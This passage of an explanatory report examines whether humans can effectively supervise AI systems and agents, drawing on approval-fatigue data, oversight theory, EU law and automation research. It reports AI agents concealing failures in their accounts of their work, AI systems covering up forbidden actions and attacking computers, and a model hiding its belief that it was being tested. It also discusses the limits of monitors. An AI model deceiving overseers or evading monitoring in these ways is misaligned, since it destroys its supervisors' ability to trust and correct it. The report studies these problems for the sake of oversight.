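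Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many Claude Code users in August, so it had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have done different work in each.

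Many users had already stopped approving individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among experienced users the share was over 40 per cent, but they also interrupted the agent more often, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users may have found a better use for their attention than approving every request, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

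### When checking less makes sense

People who check a reliable system less are not necessarily making a mistake. Checking takes time, and most of the time spent rechecking correct answers is wasted. A check is worth making when

e × c × L > k

where e is the chance that an item contains an error, c is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs an hour. If 10 per cent of items contain errors, the check saves 4.8 minutes on average. If only 2 per cent do, it saves slightly less than the minute it takes, and a sensible person would stop.

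The overall result can improve even when people become much less careful. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Situation | Items | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, careful user | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better system, relaxed user | 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Better system, relaxed user, ten times the work | 10,000 | 200 | 30% | 140 |

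With the better system, the user could stop checking altogether and still let through no more errors than before, but only because the system has improved so much. If the better system made 50 errors per 1,000 instead of 20, the relaxed user would let through 35, more than the careful user of the weaker system. This may have happened with Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

The third row shows the more common worry about AI, because people tend to produce more work when it becomes easier. To get back to 20 errors, the user would have to catch 90 per cent of the AI's errors while checking ten times as many items. Whether 140 errors are worse than 20 depends on the work. The user also has 9,860 correct items instead of 980, and if these are separate product descriptions for an online shop, the owner is probably better off. If they are changes to one payment system, the errors accumulate in that system,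 and a single bad one may cause a serious failure.

The best real-world support for the objection comes from breast screening. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Radiologists in the trial were presumably as open to bad suggestions as those in Dratsch's experiment, but the AI helped them more often than it misled them. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

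To cut back on checks in this way, users need a fairly good idea of the system's error rate, which they often don't have. The Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates themselves. A good average can also mislead users, because a system that is excellent at routine cases may be poor at the unusual ones, where people most want a second opinion.

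Complacency matters little when mistakes do little harm and soon become obvious. A programmer who skims an AI's change to a private script will find out about a mistake when the script crashes, and can then fix it. Complacency matters much more when a mistake is serious and hard to undo, and nobody else will check the work before it takes effect. A command that deletes a company's customer records meets all of these conditions, and someone may be asked to approve it after approving fifty harmless requests that day.

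## What a human supervisor must be able to do

Someone who approves that command without reading it is present and able to refuse, but isn't supervising the agent in any useful sense. Human oversight means monitoring an AI system while being able to understand, correct, override or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation must set up oversight deliberately, by giving particular people the job and training them for it. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

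By that standard, a person who approves everything can achieve very little. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, requiring the testers' approval would have added almost nothing to the automated check. Supervisors can also do harm by overriding correct output, so a fair test must count the errors they introduce as well as those they catch.

How hard the job is depends on what the supervisor is there for. Gaube and colleagues consider taking over when the system fails the least demanding task, and spotting wrong output while the system seems to be working a harder one. The hardest is correcting the wrong output and leaving the rest alone so reliably that the person and the AI do better together than either would separately. The physicians in Goh's trial didn't achieve this, since they did worse with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone.

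### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really reduce the risk | The stop button doesn't work |
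| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | A warning leaves only seconds to work out what is wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A racist admissions officer overrides high rankings for applicants of colour |

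They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. So a supervisor whose stop button is broken is not to blame for failing to stop the machine, even if stopping it is part of the job.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. The definition is therefore poor at predicting who will succeed, since one can always say after a radiologist misses a tumour that she didn't know enough. The definition works better as a checklist, because different failures need different remedies. For example, a stop button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it, and a clearer display won't correct bad intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the job motivating could encourage better intentions, though it acknowledges that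 design may not stop someone determined to do the job badly.

Sterz and colleagues left skill off the list because it works through the other conditions, mainly by helping people to know what is going on. A doctor who has lost the skill of reading scans still sees the same image and has the same right to overrule the software, but she learns less from the image.

### A radiologist and a programmer

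Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of a bleed. A radiologist using it is in a fairly good position to supervise it. She has the scan itself, which doesn't depend on the software, and years of training in reading such scans. She can write a report that contradicts the software, and she presumably wants the patient to recover.

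Her working conditions can still undermine her oversight. If the software also sets the order in which she reads the scans, a patient whose bleed it has missed may wait for hours at the bottom of the list, and her disagreement may then come too late to help. If she has to write a justification when she overrules the software but not when she agrees with it, agreeing becomes easier. Sterz and colleagues warn that holding supervisors accountable can backfire in this way.

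She also can't tell from one patient at a time how often the software misses a bleed. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the person using the system from others who oversee it, whose role they call systemic oversight. A senior radiologist might audit a sample of diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer might watch for a decline in the software's accuracy over several weeks. The safety officer would be too late to help today's patient but could find a pattern that no doctor at the bedside would notice. The Epic Sepsis Model lacked this kind of checking while hundreds of hospitals were using it. Gaube and colleagues also add a further layer of people who enforce regulations and contracts.

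A programmer supervising a coding agent has more power than the radiologist in some respects. She can refuse a command, stop the agent or throw away its changes. But if the agent deletes a database that nobody backed up, she can do almost nothing to reverse it.

She is weaker on knowledge, because when an agent repairs the delivery charge at the online shop, she hasn't traced the fault herself and has to reconstruct what caused it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but the bad repair to the delivery charge would have passed a simple test.

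The radiologist has a scan that the AI did not produce, but much of what the programmer reads comes from the agent she is checking. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work, including reports that conceal failures. The programmer can get independent evidence by reading the code or writing her own test, but that takes some of the skill and time the agent was supposed to save.

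### Losing track of the situation

Even a skilled supervisor may not know enough about the situation when something goes wrong. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The Boeing pilots who tuned the radio correctly but flew the wrong heading had lost some situation awareness. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a machine do a task are worse at taking over than people who have been doing it themselves.

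Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated car journey, in which people chose routes with help from an expert system. The level of control ranged from people choosing every route alone to the program deciding everything. At the levels in between, the program recommended a route, asked for consent to its choice, or went ahead unless the person objected. The program then failed, and people had to choose for themselves.

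People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. Keeping some control reduced this loss of awareness. People using full automation could still perceive the basic facts of the situation but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving information about it.

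This problem differs from deskilling, because people don't forget how to choose a route during one experiment. It can affect an expert on her first day with a new system, and practising the skill outside work might not prevent it. How much it matters depends on how long the supervisor has to work out what is happening. A pilot may have seconds to understand what the aircraft is doing, whereas a programmer can often stop the agent and spend an afternoon reading its code.

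Asking users to approve each of an agent's actions keeps them involved only if they think about what they are approving, and approval fatigue makes that less likely as the requests accumulate. The experiment therefore may not support this practice, even though consent was one of its intermediate levels.

### What agents add

A system that rates a scan produces one result for a person to check, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces anything its user asked for. The finished work may not reveal that one of those actions was harmful. For example, an agent could write an excellent sales report after copying customers' private details to a public folder. Testing beforehand can't cover every such case, because agents choose their own steps and nobody can list all the possible sequences.

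The pace is a problem even for a perfectly attentive reviewer. If checking takes t minutes per action and the agent takes n actions an hour, the share that one person can review is at most

60 / (t × n)

A reviewer who needs one minute per action can check 60 actions an hour. If an AI agent takes 200 actions an hour, she can check at most 30 per cent of them. Over an eight-hour day, at least 1,120 actions would go unchecked, and checking them would take her another 18 hours and 40 minutes. If she supervises three such agents, she can check at most 10 per cent of their actions.

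Suppose that one of the 200 actions is harmful and she picks 60 to read at random. She has a 30 per cent chance of reading the harmful one. If she recognises half of the harmful actions she reads, her chance of catching it is 15 per cent. She could make the agent wait for her approval before each action, but it would then complete only 60 actions an hour and lose most of the speed that made it attractive.

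The calculation overstates the difficulty in one way, since many actions are harmless, such as opening a file. If an automated filter picks out the 20 riskiest actions, she has three minutes for each, but she never sees what the filter misses. The calculation also leaves out how actions depend on each other. Deleting a folder at step 150 may be sensible or disastrous depending on whether the agent copied its contents at step 12, so if she reads a random third of the steps, she may understand much less than a third of what the agent did.

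Mitchell and colleagues also emphasise that the user of an agent is usually its supervisor too. She wants the work finished but is also supposed to delay it if necessary. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness. A hospital can give the checking to a separate clinical safety officer, but someone using a coding agent at home has to fill both roles.

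Gaube and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to supervise each action as it happens when several agents interact. They suggest adding restrictions before the agents start. An agent without permission to delete customer records can't delete them, however inattentive its user is. Someone then has to decide in advance which permissions could cause trouble.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using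 the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of the law's requirements concern the supervisor's power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues found little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions, although fines give organisations a reason to care about them.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable supervisors to stay aware that people may trust a system's output too readily. Awareness is a modest goal, and explaining such errors to people beforehand only partly helped in Skitka's follow-up experiment. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the requirement will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist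 has for each scan.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, caught no more errors than people working alone.

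These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
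| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The radiologist's software would probably fall under the August 2028 date. Even then, the Commission can limit the requirement where other product law protects people at least as well. Programming is not one of the listed uses, so Article 14 generally won't cover the agent at the online shop. The same amendments weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

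### Could oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when the evidence suggests people mostly can't. The rules then fail, and they also give an agency a reason to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person will supposedly check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

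One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing in Wisconsin involved a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the limitations and didn't treat the score as decisive. The court relied on judges to use discretion, although a high score can influence even a judge who knows its limitations. We can't know whether the court would have banned the scores if it had trusted judges less, so the case illustrates Green's argument but doesn't prove it.

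Green's evidence that people are poor supervisors is strong but not uniform. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues, which found that staff were more likely to override risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Besides the score, the staff had the caller's account and the family's records. A programmer reading an agent's own report has no such independent evidence. Radiologists working with AI also got good results in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but no group in that trial had AI read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists' checking contributed.

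The best answer to Green is that these results call for rules that set conditions for human supervision. A rule could require that supervisors have independent evidence, enough time and real authority, and that someone else monitor the results over many cases. If an agency is going to use a system anyway, removing the supervisor would leave nobody to correct even the obvious mistakes.

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat, and his proposal is close to this answer. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt the algorithm. He and his critics differ mainly over what should happen when that evidence is missing. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined it clearly, while Green would make the agency wait until it has the evidence.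 For decisions such as prison sentences, his position seems safer, because a person wrongly sentenced can't get the years back. Article 14 falls short of his position because it requires that people can oversee a system effectively but doesn't itself require anyone to count how many of the system's errors those people catch.

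## The argument that reliance undermines supervision, premise by premise

A supervisor who meets every condition for effective oversight on her first day could fail some of them ten years later if the AI she supervises has taken over the work that taught her to judge its output. Psychologists who study automation have worried about this for more than forty years, and the rise of AI agents has revived the argument.

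### Three versions of the worry

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants that operators no longer ran by hand. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought operators were unreliable. But they left operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting, she makes few adjustments and the output rises smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching the automation may handle the plant like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether a fault or her own clumsiness is causing the swings. She takes over only when something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

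Bainbridge made a similar argument about mental skills. People find it easier to recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't give them that practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

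Attention was a separate problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Her paper is five pages long and reports no new experiment. It is mostly careful reasoning from other people's studies, about machines that followed fixed rules.

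*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) found the same worry among the company's own staff. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with its coding agent. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by overusing it. The paper calls this the "paradox of supervision". One employee was much more worried about becoming unable to use AI safely than about becoming unable to code alone.

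Some of the others dismissed the worry. One said their engineering skills were definitely fading, but that they no longer needed them and could get them back. Another objected that talk of "getting rusty" assumes programming will one day go back to how it was before AI. A third thought AI had sped up their learning in some areas.

The first two replies respond well to the fear of having to write code by hand again. They are less convincing about supervision, because someone who never writes code again may still have to recognise bad code. Skills that could come back are also little use to a supervisor who doesn't notice she needs them. Anthropic didn't test anyone's skill or report how many people held each view. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

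Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage can spread to the AI. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by whether users approve of their actions. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads well. If training treats her approval as a success, the model will learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next supervisor's job harder. A model that could predict what people won't inspect might also hide its failures there.

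This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a possibility and don't measure it. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and count this as a further loss of human correction. But AI feedback would also weaken the loop, because a tired person's careless approvals would have less influence on training.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that supervising is itself harmful has less support than Bainbridge's claim about lost practice. Approving one request after another wears down people's attention, but it presumably recovers after a rest. Much of the evidence they cite for lasting damage, such as the brain-recording study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, concerns AI use in general rather than supervision in particular.

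The part that these three sources largely share can be written as five premises:

1. AI will keep making serious errors that a competent person could catch.
2. Catching those errors takes attention and skill in the task.
3. Attention and skill both depend on doing the work.
4. Relying on AI removes that work.
5. Nothing else replaces it.

If all five premises are true, human supervision gets weaker as people depend on it for more. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, if a machine could catch the errors instead, people's loss of the skill wouldn't matter for safety.

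### Will there still be errors that people can catch?

AI systems currently do misbehave and make mistakes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. AI also still makes mistakes in mathematics, although it has improved enormously there. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems ten problems each in October and had 30 experts grade the answers. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. The reviewers found major errors in every answer from a system built on the openly available model Kimi K3.

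The best objection is that errors are becoming rarer. The two leading systems in that test each solved two more problems than in the previous round. If the trend continues, errors may eventually be so rare that it hardly matters whether anyone can catch them.

But rare errors are also harder for people to catch. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 pieces of work a day. If one in 20 contains a serious error, she meets two or three a day and has good reason to stay alert. If one in 5,000 does, she meets one about every five months. Bainbridge thought operators would stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time. She also warned that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is too late, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

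The remaining errors are probably subtler as well, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. This creates a different difficulty for the argument. If an error is too subtle for anyone to catch, a supervisor's loss of skill makes no difference, because she would have missed the error anyway. Bainbridge described something close to this when she wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, its staff have no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

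So human skill helps supervision only while AI makes errors that are serious enough to matter and plain enough for a person to see. AI clearly makes such errors today in programming, law and medicine, but any claim about how long this will last is a forecast. Mitchell and colleagues reply that some failures are unavoidable, because flexible systems serve people whose needs conflict. They are probably right about errors that come from misunderstanding what somebody wants, but those errors often take little technical skill to catch, as when a customer asks for a blue website and gets a green one.

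### When checking is easier than doing

The second premise is that catching errors takes skill in the task. It often takes much less skill than doing the task. For example, diners can tell that a meal is bad even if they couldn't have cooked it. Several of Anthropic's engineers chose to delegate tasks that were easier to check than to do. One told Anthropic that Claude was amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

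The most extreme example now comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, it puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

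Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish.

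The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Independent mathematicians had run several proof-checking programs on it, and their announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), expressed "full confidence" in the result. People can establish that the proof is valid without following the argument, being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis themselves, or concentrating for 14 years, so the second premise is false for at least one important kind of checking.

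#### What people still had to judge

Eight days before the Lean community certified the proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such a result. Torres lists them:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A person who understands both |
| Does the code compile? | A computer |
| Does the code prove the stated theorem? | A computer |
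| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's core program? | Mostly other checking programs, written separately |

The first question was fairly manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, has a version of it. It was harder for OpenAI's proof, announced in October, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts agreed to examine the proof.

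Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard part was deciding whether it proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced. At first the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A proof checker would still have accepted the weaker theorem, because it only checks that the steps lead to the statement it is given. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

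In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described this work, in which they compared the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version of the argument with the informal one. Someone who only knew how to run Lean couldn't have made these comparisons.

People also have to work out what a proof means. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts the company released in late October, including its work on quantum field theory, as "raw research data", which outside experts were to help turn into understanding. A mathematician who wants to use a proof's method on another problem has to understand the proof, even if she is sure the theorem is true.

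Proof checkers don't show who deserves credit either. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on. The reviewers for First Proof judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited the literature adequately.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries. Mathematicians have an obvious interest in remaining needed, but the Yang–Mills case supports their recommendations.

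#### Work without an exact definition

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a contract fair to both sides or a diagnosis right for a patient with three illnesses. Programmers can write exact tests for some of what a program should do, but someone has to think of the right tests.

A security engineer told Anthropic that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. It took experience to see the danger. The second premise therefore seems well supported for most professional work. It fails where people can define success exactly and a machine can test for it, though someone still needs the skill to write the definition.

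### Do skill and attention depend on doing the work?

An engineer in Anthropic's study explained that people who track down a difficult bug by hand read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug, but that teaches them how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns much less about the rest of the system.

The evidence for this is strongest for beginners. People who got answers from AI during practice often did worse later without it, although some who used it to understand a topic learned more. The evidence is weaker for experts. The accountants who relied on automation for more than a decade forgot routine tasks, but the colonoscopy studies don't establish that experienced doctors lose their skill for long. Less involvement affects attention sooner, since people who let a program choose their route lost track of the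 situation within a single experiment.

Perhaps the most serious objection to this premise is that checking work also exercises skill. One engineer told Anthropic that at least 70 per cent of their job had become reviewing and revising code. Someone who does this all day gets plenty of practice at reading code critically, which is the skill a supervisor needs. The trial with patent lawyers supports the objection, because senior lawyers who had used AI for three months were better than their peers at correcting an application without its help.

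Whether checking maintains a person's skill probably depends on whether she finds out when she was wrong. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only through "use and feedback about its effectiveness". A programmer who approves a faulty change may find out within the hour, when the program crashes, while a lawyer who approves a badly worded clause may not find out for years, if ever. The lawyer therefore gets less practice than the programmer at telling good work from bad, even if she approves just as much of it.

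The senior lawyers had also learned to draft before AI could do it for them, and the juniors in the trial showed no average gain. A senior engineer at Anthropic similarly said they could tell what a good answer looked like because they had learned programming "the hard way", and thought they would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving if they were starting out now. Reviewing may well be enough to maintain a skill, but it is much less clear that someone can acquire one by reviewing alone, and no study has followed people for long enough to find out.

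### Does reliance remove the work?

People can use AI heavily and still do most of the work. On average, the staff in Anthropic's survey used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent. They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it. Using Claude to build a data dashboard that nobody would have built by hand doesn't deprive anyone of practice. By a rough calculation, Claude was helping with something they would otherwise have done themselves in about 43 per cent of their work, and they were still involved in much of that.

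This was in August 2025, and human involvement was falling. Over the previous six months, the average longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input had risen from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per session had fallen from 6.2 to 4.1. A year later, AI agents at the company were working far more hours than the employees. The fourth premise looks increasingly true of programmers there, but it wasn't true of the Polish endoscopists, who kept practising without AI.

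People don't always want to give up the work. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control during the night shift unless managers were there to stop them. Anthropic's engineers tended to keep the tasks they found exciting and hand the boring ones to Claude, and a few deliberately did some work without it to maintain their skills. But enjoyment is an unreliable guide to which skills matter for supervision. Someone who loves designing software and hates debugging will hand over the debugging, which is the part most like checking an AI's code.

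Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Both points are reasonable, but they apply better to attention than to skill. A company that wanted its engineers to keep their skills could set aside time for unaided work however quickly the agents improved, though whether it would pay for that time depends on its incentives.

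Reliance can also weaken supervision without removing any practice, which the premise leaves out. Many people at Anthropic used Claude for work outside their own field. One engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complicated user interface with Claude and told the surprised designers that Claude had done it. This engineer hadn't lost any skill in interface design, but may have had too little to notice a subtle mistake. As AI lets people take on more kinds of work, they will more often have to supervise work they never learned to do.

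### Can something else do the checking?

The premise that nothing else replaces human practice is too strong. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check caught far more of them than the human testers did. AI also helps readers check mathematics. On 21 November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a separate, human-written 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, far less time than anyone would need to read it carefully.

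In these cases AI either did better than human checkers or made them much faster. AI also doesn't get bored after half an hour. The argument therefore holds only if there is something wrong with relying on AI to check AI.

#### Errors that the maker and the checker share

The main danger is that the two systems make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may misunderstand the same things, and a checker with the same misunderstanding as the maker will see nothing wrong. The number of errors that get through is

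errors left = errors made × share of those errors that the checker misses

The share of errors that a checker misses has to be measured on errors made by the system it will check. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 changes to a program and 200 contain errors. A second AI misses 10 per cent of errors in a general test, so the company expects it to miss 20. If half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the checker might miss 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It would then miss 80 of the shared errors and 10 of the others, or 90 in total.

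These figures are invented, and the real overlap could be much smaller or larger. It should also vary with the kind of checker. A copy of Claude is likely to share Claude's misunderstandings, but Lean's core program is unlikely to, because it follows fixed logical rules and learned nothing from Claude's training text.

A human supervisor adds most when she notices things the automated checker misses, which people don't always do. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught very few of the commands that the automated check had missed. But a person may have information that neither system has. The owner of the online shop knows that some customers really do order two separate deliveries, while a second AI that has read only the same complaint as the first would have to guess.

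#### Looking inside the model

Another approach, called interpretability, is to examine what happens inside an AI system as well as what it produces. While a language model works, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of AI models to translate these numbers into text. The first model writes a description of the numbers, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the original information.

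The team used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. No supervisor, however skilled, could have known this from the model's output alone.

However, both translating models start as copies of the model they examine, so the worry about shared errors applies here too. Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the second model might reconstruct the numbers accurately from a description that would mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods, and they report that the descriptions became more informative during training.

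Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026 Lindsey judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely, towards safety work that could help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is less useful. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar shift by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

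The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious, warning that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. Anthropic would benefit from being able to say that its tools were ready, so its doubts about them are fairly credible.

Mitchell and colleagues also reply to people who expect better tools to solve the problem. They argue that using an AI system weakens the mental abilities people need to make use of its explanations, and that those explanations can make people trust the system too much. The second point is a good one, but the first assumes that people have already lost those abilities, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

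#### How many people need the skill?

Even with much better tools, somebody will have to decide whether to trust them. Bainbridge raised this problem by asking who notices when the alarm is broken. But judging the tools may take far fewer people than checking everything by hand. A few specialists can maintain a compiler that millions of programmers use without understanding it. If AI checkers become as dependable as compilers, most programmers could lose the ability to judge code without much effect on safety, as long as the specialists keep theirs.

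Unlike a compiler, though, an AI that checks whether a contract protects a client has no exact definition of a correct answer to meet. A law firm would need people who can judge contracts independently to find out how often the AI is wrong, and it would need to replace those people as they retire.

### Where the argument is weakest

The premises about errors and skill are well supported for most professional work today. Beginners seem to need practice that AI can take away. There is much less evidence that experts lose their judgement, and the amount of work people hand over to AI varies greatly between jobs. The argument relies most heavily on the predictions that AI will keep making errors that skilled people could catch, and that no other way of catching them will become good enough in time. Both could be true, but neither follows from the evidence on skill.

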